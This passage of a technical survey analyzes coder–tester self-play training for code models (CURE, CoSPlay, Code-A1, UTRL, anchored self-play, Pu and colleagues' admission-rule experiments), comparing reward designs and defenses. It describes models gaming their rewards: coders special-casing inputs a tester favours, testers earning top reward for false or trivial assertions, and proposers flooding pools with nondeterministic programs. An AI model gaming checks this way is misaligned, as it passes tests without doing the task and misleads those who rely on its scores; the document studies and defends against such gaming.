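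Wang and colleagues also tried the simpler reward, which gives 1 whenever all correct candidates pass. After training with it, p_01 was 42.2 percent and p_00 was 14.7 percent, both higher than under the full reward. If 70 percent of the tests were correct under both rewards, μ would be 0.36 for the simpler reward and 0.42 for the full one. The tester trained on the simpler reward would then need about a third more tests for the same guarantee.

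In another experiment, a trained 4-billion-parameter tester was the only source of reward for a 14-billion-parameter coder over 150 steps. The coder improved about as much as one trained on ground-truth tests. This is encouraging for problems without tests, but the tester's own training had relied on trusted tests, and the tester stayed fixed while the coder trained.

### Errors in the trusted tests

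CURE inherits the blind spots of the ground-truth tests that label its candidates. If those tests include no all-negative list, the two buggy candidates pass them all and count as correct. Now add a ninth candidate that returns the sum of the whole list, which the ground-truth tests do reject. The two "correct" candidates and the ninth all fail test B, so B's reward drops from +2 to 0, while the test "[3, -5] gives 3" earns +1. CURE therefore rewards the tester for catching a bug that the ground-truth tests already catch, but not for finding a new one.

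Trusted tests can also reject correct programs, as the older CodeContests tests did on thousands of problems. CURE's training problems come from that dataset, so unless its subset lacks this fault, the tests for some problems mark every candidate wrong, even the correct ones.

### Batches with no correct candidate

When no candidate counts as correct, the formula gives its highest reward to false assertions. Suppose all eight candidates are wrong. W is 8, and the condition that every correct candidate passes holds automatically because there are none. The reward becomes 8 minus the number of passes, which is the number of failures. D earns +8, a trivial test earns 0, and a valid test that catches five of the eight earns +5. This is the failure-share rule again, applied when the tester has the least chance of catching a bug honestly. Under the literal reading of the printed formula, D earns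 0 and the trivial test −8, so D still earns the most.

CURE's proof starts from a pair of one correct and one wrong program, so it doesn't cover batches without such a pair. The appendix that turns the proof into a reward makes no exception for these batches. The README of the released code lists reward assignment as one of four modules but doesn't mention them either. Anyone who reuses the code should check that module for a rule that skips these batches, and add one if it's missing.

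It isn't rare for all 16 attempts at a problem to fail. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved CodeContests problems in 21.2 percent of its attempts. If all problems were equally hard for it, all 16 attempts would fail on about 2 percent of them. Real problems vary in difficulty, which raises this share. On Codeforces problems, where the model's success rate was 5.4 percent, the share is at least 41 percent.

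Skipping the batch is safe, but the tester then learns nothing from the hardest problems. A designer could instead keep programs that passed the ground-truth tests earlier in training and add one to the batch. Adding one correct program brings D's reward down to 0, while the test that catches five of the eight keeps its +5. This protects only weakly against forbidden inputs, because the added program may happen to pass C, just as the reference solution does.

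The opposite batch, with every candidate correct, is harmless but uninformative. W is 0 and so is every reward, including D's.

### Doing without trusted tests

*CoSPlay* also uses no ground-truth tests. For each problem, the model first lists possible solution strategies and the ways each might fail, then writes 16 programs and 16 test inputs, half of them aimed at those failures. It works out the expected output for each input four times and keeps the test only if at least three of the answers agree.

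The main danger in this setting is a wrong test and a wrong program that share a mistake. The program passes the test, so each makes the other look better. The paper calls such a pair spuriously coupled. Its remedy is a cycle of four steps, which the system repeats up to five times, running the whole table again after each change:

1. Replace every program that fails all the tests.
2. Find the test with the lowest pass rate above zero. Show the model this test and the programs that pass it, and ask for a new test that avoids the same suspicious agreement.
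3. Find the test with the highest pass rate below 1, and have the model repair every program that fails it.
4. Replace the tests that every program passes and the tests that none passes.

In the running example, step 1 changes nothing, because every candidate passes A. Step 2 replaces C, which half the candidates pass. Step 3 uses B to repair the two buggy programs, and step 4 replaces A and D. This outcome is ideal but depends partly on luck. If C were not in the pool, B would have the lowest pass rate above zero, and step 2 would replace it before step 3 could use it. A pool of 16 tests makes this less likely. The paper presents the lowest pass rate only as a practical proxy for the test most likely to be coupled.

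If several programs tie for the most tests passed, the system runs them on new random inputs, without expected outputs, and groups the programs whose outputs match. It then picks a program from the largest group.

The paper shows that pass counts can identify correct programs only if the share of correct tests exceeds p_00/(1 − p_01 + p_00), which is CURE's condition μ > 0 rearranged. Judging tests by how many programs pass them is easier because it works at any share of correct programs, provided that incorrect programs pass correct tests at least as often as they pass incorrect tests.

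The results below are averages over four benchmarks. The last column shows the results of using each model's tests to choose among programs written by an untrained Qwen2.5 7B, which separates the value of the tests from the quality of the model's own programs.

| Model | Right tests (%) | Correct programs (%) | Best of 16 (%) | Picking another model's programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.6 | 19.0 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
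| Qwen2.5 7B after the cycles | 78.3 | 23.3 | 33.2 | 31.9 |
| CURE 7B | 54.9 | 22.5 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| CURE 7B after the cycles | 78.3 | 27.7 | 38.6 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32.4 | 23.9 | 33.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B after the cycles | 77.6 | 30.8 | 42.0 | 34.0 |
| CURE 14B | 82.4 | 30.1 | 41.8 | 33.6 |
| CURE 14B after the cycles | 80.1 | 36.0 | 46.2 | 34.1 |

With no trusted data, the untrained models caught up with CURE's, but they needed many more model calls per problem. Test accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness here. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model's test accuracy ended 23 points higher than that of CURE's model, but it was only about one point better at choosing programs. This is probably because the agreement filter favours inputs whose answers are easy to work out, and those inputs catch fewer bugs.

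### When most candidates share the mistake

Suppose the proportions in the running example were reversed, with two correct candidates and six buggy ones, and the tests were A, B and E. Six of the eight candidates pass E and only two pass B, so Step 2 treats B as the suspicious test and replaces it. Step 3 then "repairs" the two correct programs to pass E, so all eight return 0 for a list of negative numbers. Choosing the largest group of matching outputs gives the same wrong answer. Working out the expected output four times doesn't help if the model misunderstands the problem the same way each time.

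On negative lists, the buggy programs never pass a correct test (p_01 = 0) and always pass E (p_00 = 1). Both thresholds in the paper's conditions therefore become one half, and the method amounts to a majority vote.

A bug that every candidate shares is even worse. No program passes B, so step 3 never tries it, because that step uses only tests that at least one program passes. The paper notes that a test no program passes may be a valid test for a shared bug, so the cycle doesn't remove such tests at the start. But step 4 still discards B unless the repairs in step 3 happen to fix the bug.

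Wrong programs usually seem to disagree with each other. In the paper's experiments, correct programs concentrated in large groups with matching outputs, while most wrong ones were in groups of one or two. Qwen2.5 7B wrote correct programs for Codeforces problems only 5 percent of the time, a rate at which a majority vote should fail, but the cycles still raised its best-of-16 score there from 7.1 to 16.8 percent. These averages can hide individual problems on which a model consistently makes the same mistake.

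A few trusted tests help a lot. Xu and colleagues had an untrained 7-billion-parameter model choose among 32 of its own programs for problems in LiveCodeBench. It reached 43.01 percent accuracy with its own tests, 45.99 with only the public tests, and 46.15 with both. Using tests from a different model should also reduce mistakes shared by the code and the tests. Replacing GPT-4o-mini's own tests with those from CURE's 4-billion-parameter tester improved selection among GPT-4o-mini's programs by 5.5 points on average, and the gain for GPT-4.1-mini was 1.8 points. Some of that gain probably comes from the tests being better, not from their coming from a different model.

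*CoSPlay* does not train any model, so a shared mistake affects only the problem at hand. Rewarding a coder for this kind of agreement would train it to repeat the mistake, as in the solver runs where accuracy fell below 1 percent.

### Which failures agreement can catch

| Failure | Trusted tests label the candidates | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Caught if the batch has a correct candidate | Caught unless most candidates share the mistake |
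| Forbidden input | Caught if correct candidates disagree with the test | Caught if few candidates pass the test |
| Trivial test | Earns 0, less than a discriminating test | Replaced |
| Coder fitted to the tester's habits | Caught only where the trusted tests reach | Not caught |

Forbidden inputs get through whenever correct programs happen to behave alike on them. If five of the six correct candidates returned 0 for an empty list, seven of the eight candidates would pass C and six would pass B. Step 2 would replace B, and step 3 would use C to "repair" the one program that still crashed. With CURE's labels, C would still lose two points for that one crash. If all six returned 0, C's reward would be 0, and it would become positive if a wrong candidate crashed on the empty list. An input validator is still useful because it doesn't depend on how the candidates were written.

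Trivial tests are the easiest to detect because this requires no labels, but a good test also looks trivial when every candidate is correct.

The table does not show when a coder has learned the tester's habits. Suppose the coder has a special case for all-negative lists of length two, and the tester never writes longer all-negative lists. Then every candidate passes every test, the expected outputs are right, and the programs agree on every input the tester tries. Trusted tests expose the bug only if they include a longer all-negative list.

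## Coders that learn the tester's habits

If a tester draws inputs for a problem from a distribution Q, the coder's expected reward is the probability that its program gives the right output on a draw from Q. A correct program must give the right output on every legal input, but a program that fails only on inputs the tester rarely chooses can still earn almost the full reward, even if every test is valid.

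Let S be the buggy program with a special case for two-element lists. It returns -2 for [-5, -2] and 0 for [-3, -4, -1]. Suppose the tester never writes an all-negative list with more than two elements, and the coder's eight candidates are three correct programs, three copies of S and two copies of the original buggy program. Test B gives the correct programs and the copies of S the same advantage, +0.58, so training makes S more common. Once the original buggy program has disappeared, every candidate passes every test and the updates stop, with copies of S still among the candidates.

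### Special-casing, narrow competence and forgetting

S is an example of special-casing, in which a program contains a branch for the inputs the coder has come to expect. This pure form is probably rare, because the coder sees only its reward, never the tests, and a training run seldom returns to one problem often enough to teach the coder a particular branch. Code-A1's run took 111 steps of 256 problems from a set of 9,688, so each problem came up about three times. The examples in the problem statement are the easiest inputs to special-case, because the coder can read them. A white-box tester is a good defence, because it can read the branch in S and test it on a three-element list.

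Narrow competence leaves no such mark in the program. Over thousands of problems, the coder learns habits that suit the inputs its tester tends to generate and neglects other inputs. For example, a tester that has to work out each expected output by reasoning will favour short inputs. The coder then gets no reward for making programs fast, so a program that is too slow for the largest legal input still gets full marks.

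The tests that Wang and colleagues published for threeSum show how narrow a trained tester's choices can be. The function takes a list of numbers and a target that each triple must add up to. After training, all eight of the Code-A1 tester's tests had a target of 0 and a list with repeated numbers. A program that ignored the target and always looked for triples adding up to zero would pass all eight, but it would fail one of the eight human-written tests, which has a target of 1. Two of the tester's eight tests before training had no valid triple, but none did after training. This is only one example, and the published candidate program did use its target, so there was little reason for a white-box tester to vary it.

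The coder can forget a fix over time. It fixes a bug because the tester attacks it, and the tester then moves on to other attacks. Tests no longer reward the fix, so updates on other problems can undo it. If the tester later returns to the old attack, the cycle can repeat.

### The same failures in co-evolved programs

Researchers who evolved programs against tests had names for these outcomes. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) uses "focusing" or "overspecialization" for a player that learns to beat some opponents and neglects the others, and "coevolutionary forgetting" for losing the ability to beat an opponent. Arcuri (2009), in *Automatic Software Generation and Improvement Through Search Based Techniques*, gives a set of tests for classifying triangles and a simple wrong program that passes all of them. Arcuri also describes "mediocre stable states", in which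 the two populations cycle while their scores stay high. The scores can't reveal this because they depend on opponents that are also changing.

*Substitution of the Fittest* (2021), drawing on a 2001 analysis by Watson and Pollack, describes when each failure is likely. Over-specialisation is more likely when a problem has several objectives. Disengagement, in which one side gets too far ahead for the other to learn, is more likely when the problem favours one side. Cycling is more likely when the contest is intransitive, like rock-paper-scissors.

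The coder–tester game is intransitive only among wrong programs. Suppose the coder writes two kinds of wrong program for the largest-sum problem. Program N starts the best sum at 0. Program R ends a run at every negative number, but still considers each negative number on its own.

| Program | [-5, -2] gives -2 | [4, -1, 5] gives 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | pass | pass |
| N | fail | pass |
| R | pass | fail |

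If the tester writes only lists like the first, the coder drops N, and R can spread. The tester then does better with lists like the second, so the coder drops R, and N can return. But the correct program never loses, so each turn of the cycle should make it more common. Cycling should therefore fade on problems the coder often solves and last longest on those it rarely solves. Testing on both lists at once ends the cycle, because N and R then each score half as much as the correct program.

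### What happened to UTRL's tester over three rounds

In UTRL, Lee and colleagues trained the tester for 50 steps, then the coder for 330 steps against that tester, then the tester for another 170. The tester's discrimination reward, the share of programs it catches, fell from 0.626 to 0.375 in the second stage and rose to 0.447 in the third. The fall could mean that the coder was writing more correct programs, or that it was writing wrong programs that this tester missed.

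Both effects occurred, and the second was probably larger. Lee and colleagues' results for choosing among programs imply that the coder solved about 7.5 percent of the evaluation problems before training. It solved 15.3 percent afterwards. If correct programs never fail a valid test, the reward and accuracy determine how many wrong programs got past the tester.

| Stage | Programs that pass the tester (%) | Correct programs (%) | Wrong programs that pass (%) |
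|---|---|---|---|
| After the first tester training | 37.4 | about 7.5 | about 30 |
| After the coder training | 62.5 | 15.3 | about 47 |
| After the second tester training | 55.3 | 15.3 | about 40 |

The tester caught about two thirds of the wrong programs before the coder's training and fewer than half afterward. The coder may have learned the tester's habits, or its remaining mistakes may just be subtler ones that any small tester would miss, such as running too slowly on large inputs. Running the first-round tester on a coder trained with ground-truth tests would help separate these explanations, because that coder could not have learned the tester's habits. Lee and colleagues do not report that comparison.

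Whatever the cause, it did the coder little harm. A coder trained on ground-truth tests solved 15.9 percent of the 945 problems, only about six more than this coder. A coder trained on GPT-4o's tests levelled off below 12 percent. It may have outgrown a tester that never adapts, but GPT-4o also gets many expected outputs wrong, and those false tests could explain the plateau too.

The second round improved the tester's reward by 0.07, compared with 0.02 in the first. It also used more than three times as many steps and a learning rate five times higher, so the stronger opponent may not account for the whole gain. The second-round tests were better at picking correct programs from each of the four code generators that Lee and colleagues tried, though the tester had trained against only one of them. A third round brought no notable improvement. Lee and colleagues expect a larger tester to keep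 improving for more rounds, which is plausible but untested.

### Drift when every task is valid

A related game shows that valid training tasks aren't enough. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model both as a generator, which edits a correct program so that at least one ground-truth test fails, and as a fixer, which tries to repair it. The generator's reward is 1 if one to three of four repair attempts succeed, −0.2 if all or none do, and −1 if the bug is invalid. This rewards valid bugs of the right difficulty, whether or not they resemble bugs that people or models write.

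Choi and colleagues tested the fixer on 127 held-out tasks, each with four buggy programs. One has a bug that a person planted, another is a language model's wrong program that a person edited, and the other two are unedited mistakes by Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and gpt-oss-20b. The self-play fixer kept improving on bugs from a fixed generator, but on these four sets its repair rate rose early in training and later fell. It fell most on the two sets that people had worked on.

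| Bugs repaired (%) | No training | Fixer only, generator frozen | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human bugs | 58.3 | 58.3 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| Human-edited model bugs | 30.8 | 30.7 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen bugs | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| gpt-oss bugs | 7.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| Average | 25.8 | 27.9 | 29.1 | 36.1 |

In these scores the self-play model still beats the untrained one, including on human bugs, so "degrading" here means falling from its own peak. Choi and colleagues chose checkpoints on a separate validation set, so the scores presumably leave out the worst of the decline. With DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, self-play scored 50.8 percent on human bugs and the untrained model scored 51.6, a difference of about one task out of 127.

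One remedy uses a reference set of 900 bugs in training tasks, drawn from the same four sources. In some training episodes, the fixer repairs a reference bug instead of a generated one. The generator also earns a small bonus when its edit is more like the reference edits than its recent edits were. An embedding model measures this similarity by turning code into lists of numbers, with similar code getting similar lists.

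Mixing in the reference bugs did little by itself, raising the average repair rate from 29.1 to 29.5 percent. The similarity bonus alone raised it to 30.9 percent, and the two together raised it to 36.1 percent. Choi and colleagues explain that the bonus steers the generator while the mixing keeps the fixer training on realistic bugs. If only the fixer sees real examples, the generator keeps drifting and still supplies most of the fixer's training data.

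The results also depend on the reference set. Using only human bugs gave the best score on human bugs, 67.5 percent, but only 11.8 and 11.0 percent on the two sets of unedited model mistakes. The full reference set draws on the same four sources as the benchmark, so some of the gain comes from training on the same kinds of bug that the benchmark tests. On DebugBench, an outside benchmark, anchored self-play scored 60.3 percent, self-play 58.7 and the untrained model 55.0. Anchoring's gain over self-play was therefore 1.6 points there, compared with 7.0 on the main benchmark.

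Two other changes to self-play didn't help. When Choi and colleagues limited the generator to preset edits of the program's syntax tree, the fixer did worse than the untrained model on three of the four sets. Giving the generator and fixer separate weights lowered the self-play average from 20.9 to 19.6 percent. The same method scored 29.1 above, and Choi and colleagues don't explain the gap. So using two models in a coder–tester game probably doesn't prevent drift, though it does defend against collusion.

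### The Mistake Book

Code-A1 fights forgetting with a store of past failures that Wang and colleagues call the Mistake Book. It holds a list of tests for each problem, and each test has a counter. When a problem comes up in training, the system:

1. looks up the problem's stored tests, favouring those with the most failures;
2. runs every candidate on them, as well as on the new tests that the tester has written for it;
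3. pays the coder the average of its pass rate on the stored tests and its pass rate on the new ones;
4. adds new tests that a candidate failed, raises the counter of a stored test when code fails it and lowers the counter when code passes it;
5. deletes a test when its counter reaches zero.

The main text describes a simpler rule that deletes a stored test as soon as the coder passes it. The counter appears only in the appendix. Because of the averaging in step 3, a coder that beats the current tester but fails old tests can't earn full reward.

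Wang and colleagues removed the Mistake Book from their 1.5-billion-parameter system to measure its effect.

| | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) | BigCodeBench (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the Mistake Book | 72.69 | 63.33 | 34.82 | 56.95 |
| Without it | 69.66 | 63.94 | 33.73 | 55.78 |
| Human-written tests, no tester | 71.15 | 63.30 | 34.23 | 56.23 |

Without the Mistake Book, the live tester produced a slightly worse coder than fixed human-written tests did. The whole advantage of adversarial training at this size therefore depends on the Mistake Book, although the gaps are small and the result on MBPP+ was the opposite. The tester's combined score fell only slightly, from 7.14 to 6.99.

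Wang and colleagues conclude that the store of tests prevents the coder from forgetting. That is likely part of the explanation, but removing the store also makes the coder's reward noisier, even if the coder forgets nothing. The white-box tester writes a separate suite for each of the eight candidates, so luck affects those rewards, while the stored tests are the same for all eight. Forgetting could be measured directly by comparing the share of fixed bugs that come back with and without the store.

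As evidence of equilibrium, Wang and colleagues present curves showing that as many tests enter the store as leave it. These curves aren't conclusive either, because the same few tests could be going in and out.

### What deletion loses

A deleted test can't catch a bug that returns. Suppose the coder fails a test on an all-negative list, and the test store keeps that test but drops it once the coder learns to handle such lists. If the bug reappears, the coder isn't penalized until the tester generates another all-negative list.

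Code-A1's run was too short to show how much deleting tests from the Mistake Book matters. It visited each problem three times, so if a test was added at the first visit and deleted at the second, its absence could have an effect only at the third. Deletion would matter far more in a run with dozens of visits, and the Mistake Book's good result is weak evidence for how it would do there.

The counter reduces the problem but introduces another. The sample entries that Wang and colleagues publish have counts of 4, 5, 10 and 12. With only three visits to each problem, the system must be counting the failures of individual candidates. Suppose the eight candidates of the running example are run against B and C from the store. Two fail B, the discriminating test, and six pass it, so its counter falls by four. Four fail C, which has a forbidden input, and four pass it, so its counter doesn't change.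 The store will soon drop B and keep C. A store that keeps the most-failed tests will accumulate illegal ones, because some correct programs will continue to fail them. An input validator should therefore check every test before it enters the store.

An alternative is a full archive, which the co-evolution literature calls a hall of fame. It would catch the returning bug because it never deletes a test. *Substitution of the Fittest* notes that such archives become unwieldy as they grow. In Code-A1, the new tests take 320 runs each time a problem is visited, because each of the eight candidates runs on its own eight suites of five tests. Running all eight candidates on an archive of 1,000 tests would add 8,000 runs.

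A large archive also weakens the penalty for a returning bug. If the bug fails one of 100 stored tests, it lowers the coder's reward by 0.005 under Code-A1's rule. Failing one of the 40 new tests, even by bad luck, lowers it more, by 0.0125. Giving the archive reward only when a program passes every stored test would fix this, but then a single illegal test could deny a correct program the whole archive reward.

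A compromise is to keep one test for each distinct pattern of passes and failures across a set of saved programs, and draw a small random sample from those at each visit. The sample would need to favour tests that caught something recently in training, without dropping the rest. No published experiment compares the Mistake Book with either a full archive or a sampled one.

### Older opponents

Arcuri describes keeping archives of old individuals so that current scores depend partly on past opponents. With language models, a designer can store either the old tests or the old tester. Tests take almost no space, but those from a white-box tester target programs that the coder no longer produces. An earlier tester, restored from saved weights, can read the coder's new programs and write new tests for them, but this requires loading and running another model.

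A tester that faces only the current coder can also forget how to catch bugs the coder has stopped making, so it helps to reward the tester for catching some of the coder's old wrong programs.

Training the coder against old testers protects against forgetting and cycling, but it does not catch failures on inputs that no version of the tester has tried. If every past tester wrote only two-element all-negative lists, program S passes every test in the archive.

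### Ground-truth tests in the coder's reward

Tests from outside the game can cover those inputs. Suppose the dataset has five ground-truth tests for the largest-sum problem, hidden from both the coder and the tester, and one of them is a three-element all-negative list. The coder's reward is a weighted average of its pass rates on the generated and hidden tests, with weight w on the hidden ones. Six candidates are correct and two are copies of S, which pass every generated test but fail the hidden all-negative one. The correct programs earn 1 and the copies of S earn 1 − 0.2w.

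GRPO rescales the difference, so the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73 for any w above zero (ignoring ε). Even a small weight is therefore enough when the generated tests don't separate the candidates. A larger weight matters when the tests do separate them, for instance because one correct program drew a mislabelled or unusually hard suite.

Hidden tests bring back the labour that a live tester was supposed to save. A coder can also overfit to them over time, as it can to a live tester, so the designer needs a separate test set, never used in the reward, to evaluate the coder. The anchored self-play experiments suggest that even a small amount of trusted data can help, since the method improved results with only 50 reference bugs. Ground-truth tests for a fraction of the problems might work similarly, because narrow habits carry over from one problem to another.

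None of the coder–tester experiments described here rewarded the coder on a blend of game tests and dataset tests. Code-A1 and UTRL use only tests from the game, and TCS uses only the dataset's tests. In both Code-A1 and UTRL, ground-truth tests alone did about as well as a live tester, which indirectly suggests that a blend would bring small models only a modest benefit.

### A frozen teacher

A designer can also add a model whose weights stay fixed during training. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter student to repair bugs that a second model, the injector, planted in whole software repositories. A frozen 35-billion-parameter teacher attempted the same repairs, and its results determined which tasks the student trained on.

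The student and the teacher each make four attempts at a task. If the student fails all four and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the student learns to imitate the teacher's successful repairs. The student then tries the selected tasks again. If it now succeeds on some attempts but not all, and less often than the teacher, the task goes into GRPO training. The injector earns a reward when its bug qualifies for either kind of training.

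The teacher addresses a shortage of learning signal. In a trial with 63 planted bugs, the student failed all four attempts on 47 and succeeded on all four on 3, so GRPO could learn nothing from those 50. The 13 useful bugs came from only a few source problems, so training on them would probably produce narrow competence. The teacher solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once and 9 at least twice, and these covered source problems on which the student had no successes.

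On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 repair tasks, the student's score rose from 27.7 to 31.7 percent. Self-play without a teacher reached 29.1 percent. Adding the teacher's demonstrations to ordinary self-play, without using the teacher to select GRPO tasks or reward the injector, reached 29.9 percent. Liang and colleagues also tried selecting tasks by the gap between two frozen models instead of the gap between the teacher and the current student. This scored 28.2 percent after one round, compared with 30.2 percent for the full method. Task selection therefore has to track the current student, although a fixed opponent is still useful for measurement.

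The student still forgot a good deal, although the training also replayed earlier successful repairs. Of the 721 tasks it attempted both before and after the first round, it gained 65 successes and lost 44, a net gain of 21. Some of those losses are chance, since an agent rarely solves exactly the same tasks twice.

Coders also show signs of narrowing. When Liang and colleagues increased the number of source tasks from 101 to 1,000, the best SWE-bench Pro score rose from 32.0 to 33.3 percent. On TerminalBench, which tests command-line work and was not used in training, the score fell from 17.5 to 16.1.

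In a coder–tester game, a frozen solver could act as the teacher by showing which of the tester's inputs a capable program can handle. This would keep the tester from drifting toward impossible inputs, but the coder could still learn the tester's habits. The frozen solver also has gaps, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may exclude tasks the student could have learned in some other way.

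## Scoring bad tests low or keeping them out of training

A designer can give the tester a low score for writing a bad test, or use an admission rule, a yes-or-no check that runs before training, to keep the test away from the coder. The low score only makes the tester less likely to write such tests later. If test C runs against the eight candidates, it still makes the bug more common, whatever score the tester received. Refusing the test protects the coder immediately, but the tester may go on writing tests like C unless a refused test also lowers its reward.

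UTRL and Code-A1 use some of both methods, so their results don't show how much each method contributes. Two experiments on related games come closer to separating the two effects.

### Training with and without an admission rule

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model in the game described earlier, in which a proposer writes a Python program with an input and a solver predicts the output. The admission rule lets a proposal into the pool of training tasks only if its program is run twice and finishes both times with the same output. Without the rule, every proposal in a readable format enters the pool.

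The researchers also varied both rewards. In some runs the solver earned 1 for matching the interpreter's output, and in others it earned the share of its group of 16 that gave the same answer. The proposer always earned 1 minus the solver's accuracy over eight attempts, but the researchers measured that accuracy against either the interpreter's output or the proposer's own prediction, which could be wrong. The table shows the solver's accuracy after training, on Python and on a much simpler language.

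| Right answer in the proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Admission rule | Python (%) | Simpler language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter's | Matching the interpreter | yes | 71 | 61 |
| Interpreter's | Agreement | yes | 67 | 63 |
| Proposer's | Agreement | yes | 67 | 60 |
| Interpreter's | Matching the interpreter | no | 0.2 | 50 |
| Proposer's | Matching the interpreter | no | 0.6 | 58 |
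| Interpreter's | Agreement | no | 0.2 | 38 |
| Proposer's | Agreement | no | 0.7 | 18 |
| Before training | | | 14 | 53 |

On Python, the model learned with the rule and failed to learn without it, whichever reward was used. Pu and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested the models on predicting inputs and writing code, neither of which was the training task.

### Two routes to collapse

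A solver rewarded for agreement is rewarded for any shared answer, even a wrong one. Agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, so bad tasks give the solver more reward than good ones. Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy. Without the admission rule, the gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, which means the solver agreed almost perfectly on wrong answers. With the rule, the same reward worked almost as well as checking against the interpreter, presumably because correct answers agree and mistakes vary, as in *CoSPlay*.

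A solver that has to match the interpreter gains nothing from a shared wrong answer, yet its accuracy on Python collapsed too. Here the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output changes from run to run, such as ones that print a set of strings, which Python may order differently each time. Nobody can predict such output reliably, so the proposer, whose reward is 1 minus the solver's accuracy, gets nearly the maximum. This reward works like the failure-share rule, and the unstable program corresponds to test D.

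An uninformative reward explains why the solver stopped learning, but not why its accuracy fell from about 14 percent to below 1 percent. The same model was both proposer and solver, so the proposer's updates may have damaged the solver. Pu and colleagues did not check this by running separate models.

The simpler language controls for these effects. It has 15 operators and two integer variables, its interpreter is deterministic, and the model had never seen it before training. Without the admission rule, the runs that rewarded agreement still fell well below the starting accuracy, so that decline doesn't depend on quirks of Python. The runs that rewarded matching the interpreter stayed near the starting accuracy, because every program's output is stable. Each score comes from 150 test expressions and has a sampling error of about four points, so the 58 percent in one run without the rule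 can't be distinguished from the 60 to 63 percent in the runs with it. If the tasks are sound by construction and the reward is accurate, the rule may add little.

Pu and colleagues also found that a better-informed proposer can make things worse. Without the admission rule and with a solver rewarded for agreement, accuracy collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer's reward used the interpreter's output than when it used the proposer's own. They attribute this to the proposer writing cleaner programs when its reward uses the interpreter, which makes the 16 answers converge faster. But when both rewards used the interpreter, they attribute the collapse to unstable programs, even though the proposer had the same reward formula. These explanations can both be true only if the solver's behaviour changes what the proposer learns to write. The evidence for the speed difference is a pair of training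 curves.

### A rule that leaks

Real admission rules are imperfect, so Pu and colleagues let a fixed share of the failing programs through. In these runs, the solver's reward was based on agreement, and the proposer's reward used the proposer's own answers. When 5 percent of failing programs were admitted, the gap between training reward and true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out Python programs hardly changed, from 67.4 to 66.8 percent. That accuracy was still 65.1 percent when 20 percent were admitted, but fell to 0.4 percent at 40 percent. A broader score that included other kinds of task was still slightly above its starting value at 40 percent and fell below it only at 70 percent.

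Pu and colleagues contrast this with theory for fixed sets of tasks, which predicts harm only when a checker accepts bad items more often than good ones. Here accuracy collapsed even though the checker accepted every good program and only 40 percent of the bad ones. They attribute the difference to feedback, because the bad tasks the checker accepts also change what the proposer writes next.

A leak rate also understates how many bad items get in. If a share v of the proposals is sound and the rule admits all of those plus a share ε of the rest, the bad share of what it admits is

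ε(1 − v) / (v + ε(1 − v))

If a validator accepts every sound test and 5 percent of unsound ones (ε = 0.05), and half of the proposed tests are sound (v = 0.5), about 5 percent of the accepted tests are unsound. If only a tenth of the proposals are sound, 31 percent of the accepted tests are unsound. This share keeps rising as the tester learns to write more unsound tests, so a validator that looks accurate on a balanced sample can end up accepting mostly unsound ones.

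In another run, the researchers kept the rule strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5 percent leak, to see whether an established model could tolerate it. Accuracy stayed close to the strict run's until step 400, then fell behind, and by step 500 it was 48.1 percent, compared with 68.6 percent for the strict run. They conclude that loosening the rule late doesn't help. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, in which a 5 percent leak from the first step lowered accuracy by less than a point. Either changing the rule partway through was itself harmful, or single runs vary a good deal, in which case the exact thresholds above aren't very reliable. The difference between a strict rule and no rule is far too large for this uncertainty to matter.

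Strict filtering can also leave the solver short of new tasks. Late in the strict run, fewer than 1 percent of proposals entered the pool, and learning stalled after about 440 steps, once the solver had used up the stored tasks. Leaks of up to 20 percent did not increase the supply of usable tasks. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally seeding the pool with outside tasks.

### What carries over to coders and testers

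The experiment supports rejecting bad items, but it doesn't test a reward that penalizes them. Both proposer rewards were 1 minus accuracy, with no penalty for programs that crashed or gave unstable output, so such programs could earn the highest reward. No reward tried was enough without the rejection rule, but all of them encouraged these faults.

The admission rule was also unusually complete. A Python program defines its own correct output, so any program that runs and gives the same output each time is a valid task. Tests for a problem stated in English don't define their own correct output. In the running example, the reference solution gives the same output twice on the inputs of all four tests, including the empty list, so Pu and colleagues' rule would admit every input. A designer needs a reference solution and an input validator instead, and both can be wrong.

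The collapse by agreement applies directly to any game that rewards a coder for agreeing with its own tests or its other candidates. It applies much less to UTRL and Code-A1, where the coder's reward depends on outputs that a reference solution has confirmed. In those two, the closest thing to an unstable program is a problem with several acceptable answers.

### Planting bugs in whole repositories

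A second experiment kept the admission rule but changed the reward. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one 32-billion-parameter model to plant and repair bugs in software repositories. They started with runnable repositories, without bug reports or instructions for running the tests.

The bug-planter explores a repository and works out how to run its tests. It then submits a patch that introduces a bug, a second patch that deletes or weakens the tests that would catch it, a script, a list of test files and a parser for the results. The repairer gets the broken code and the second patch in reverse, which restores the tests and so specifies what the code must do. Before grading a repair, the system puts the original test files back, so the repairer gains nothing by editing them.

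A planted bug reaches the repairer only if it passes a series of checks. The main ones are:

- the chosen tests already exist in the repository, and enough of them pass on the original code;
- the bug changes a minimum number of files and makes a minimum number of passing tests fail;
- the weakened tests hide at least some of those failures;
- every changed file matters, so that restoring that file alone makes at least one failing test pass.

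These checks are stronger than any available for a tester that writes its own expected outputs, because the planter can choose which of the repository's tests to hide but never specifies what a correct program should return.

The planter's reward depends on the solve rate s, the share of repair attempts (typically eight) that succeed:

- −1 if any check fails
- −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

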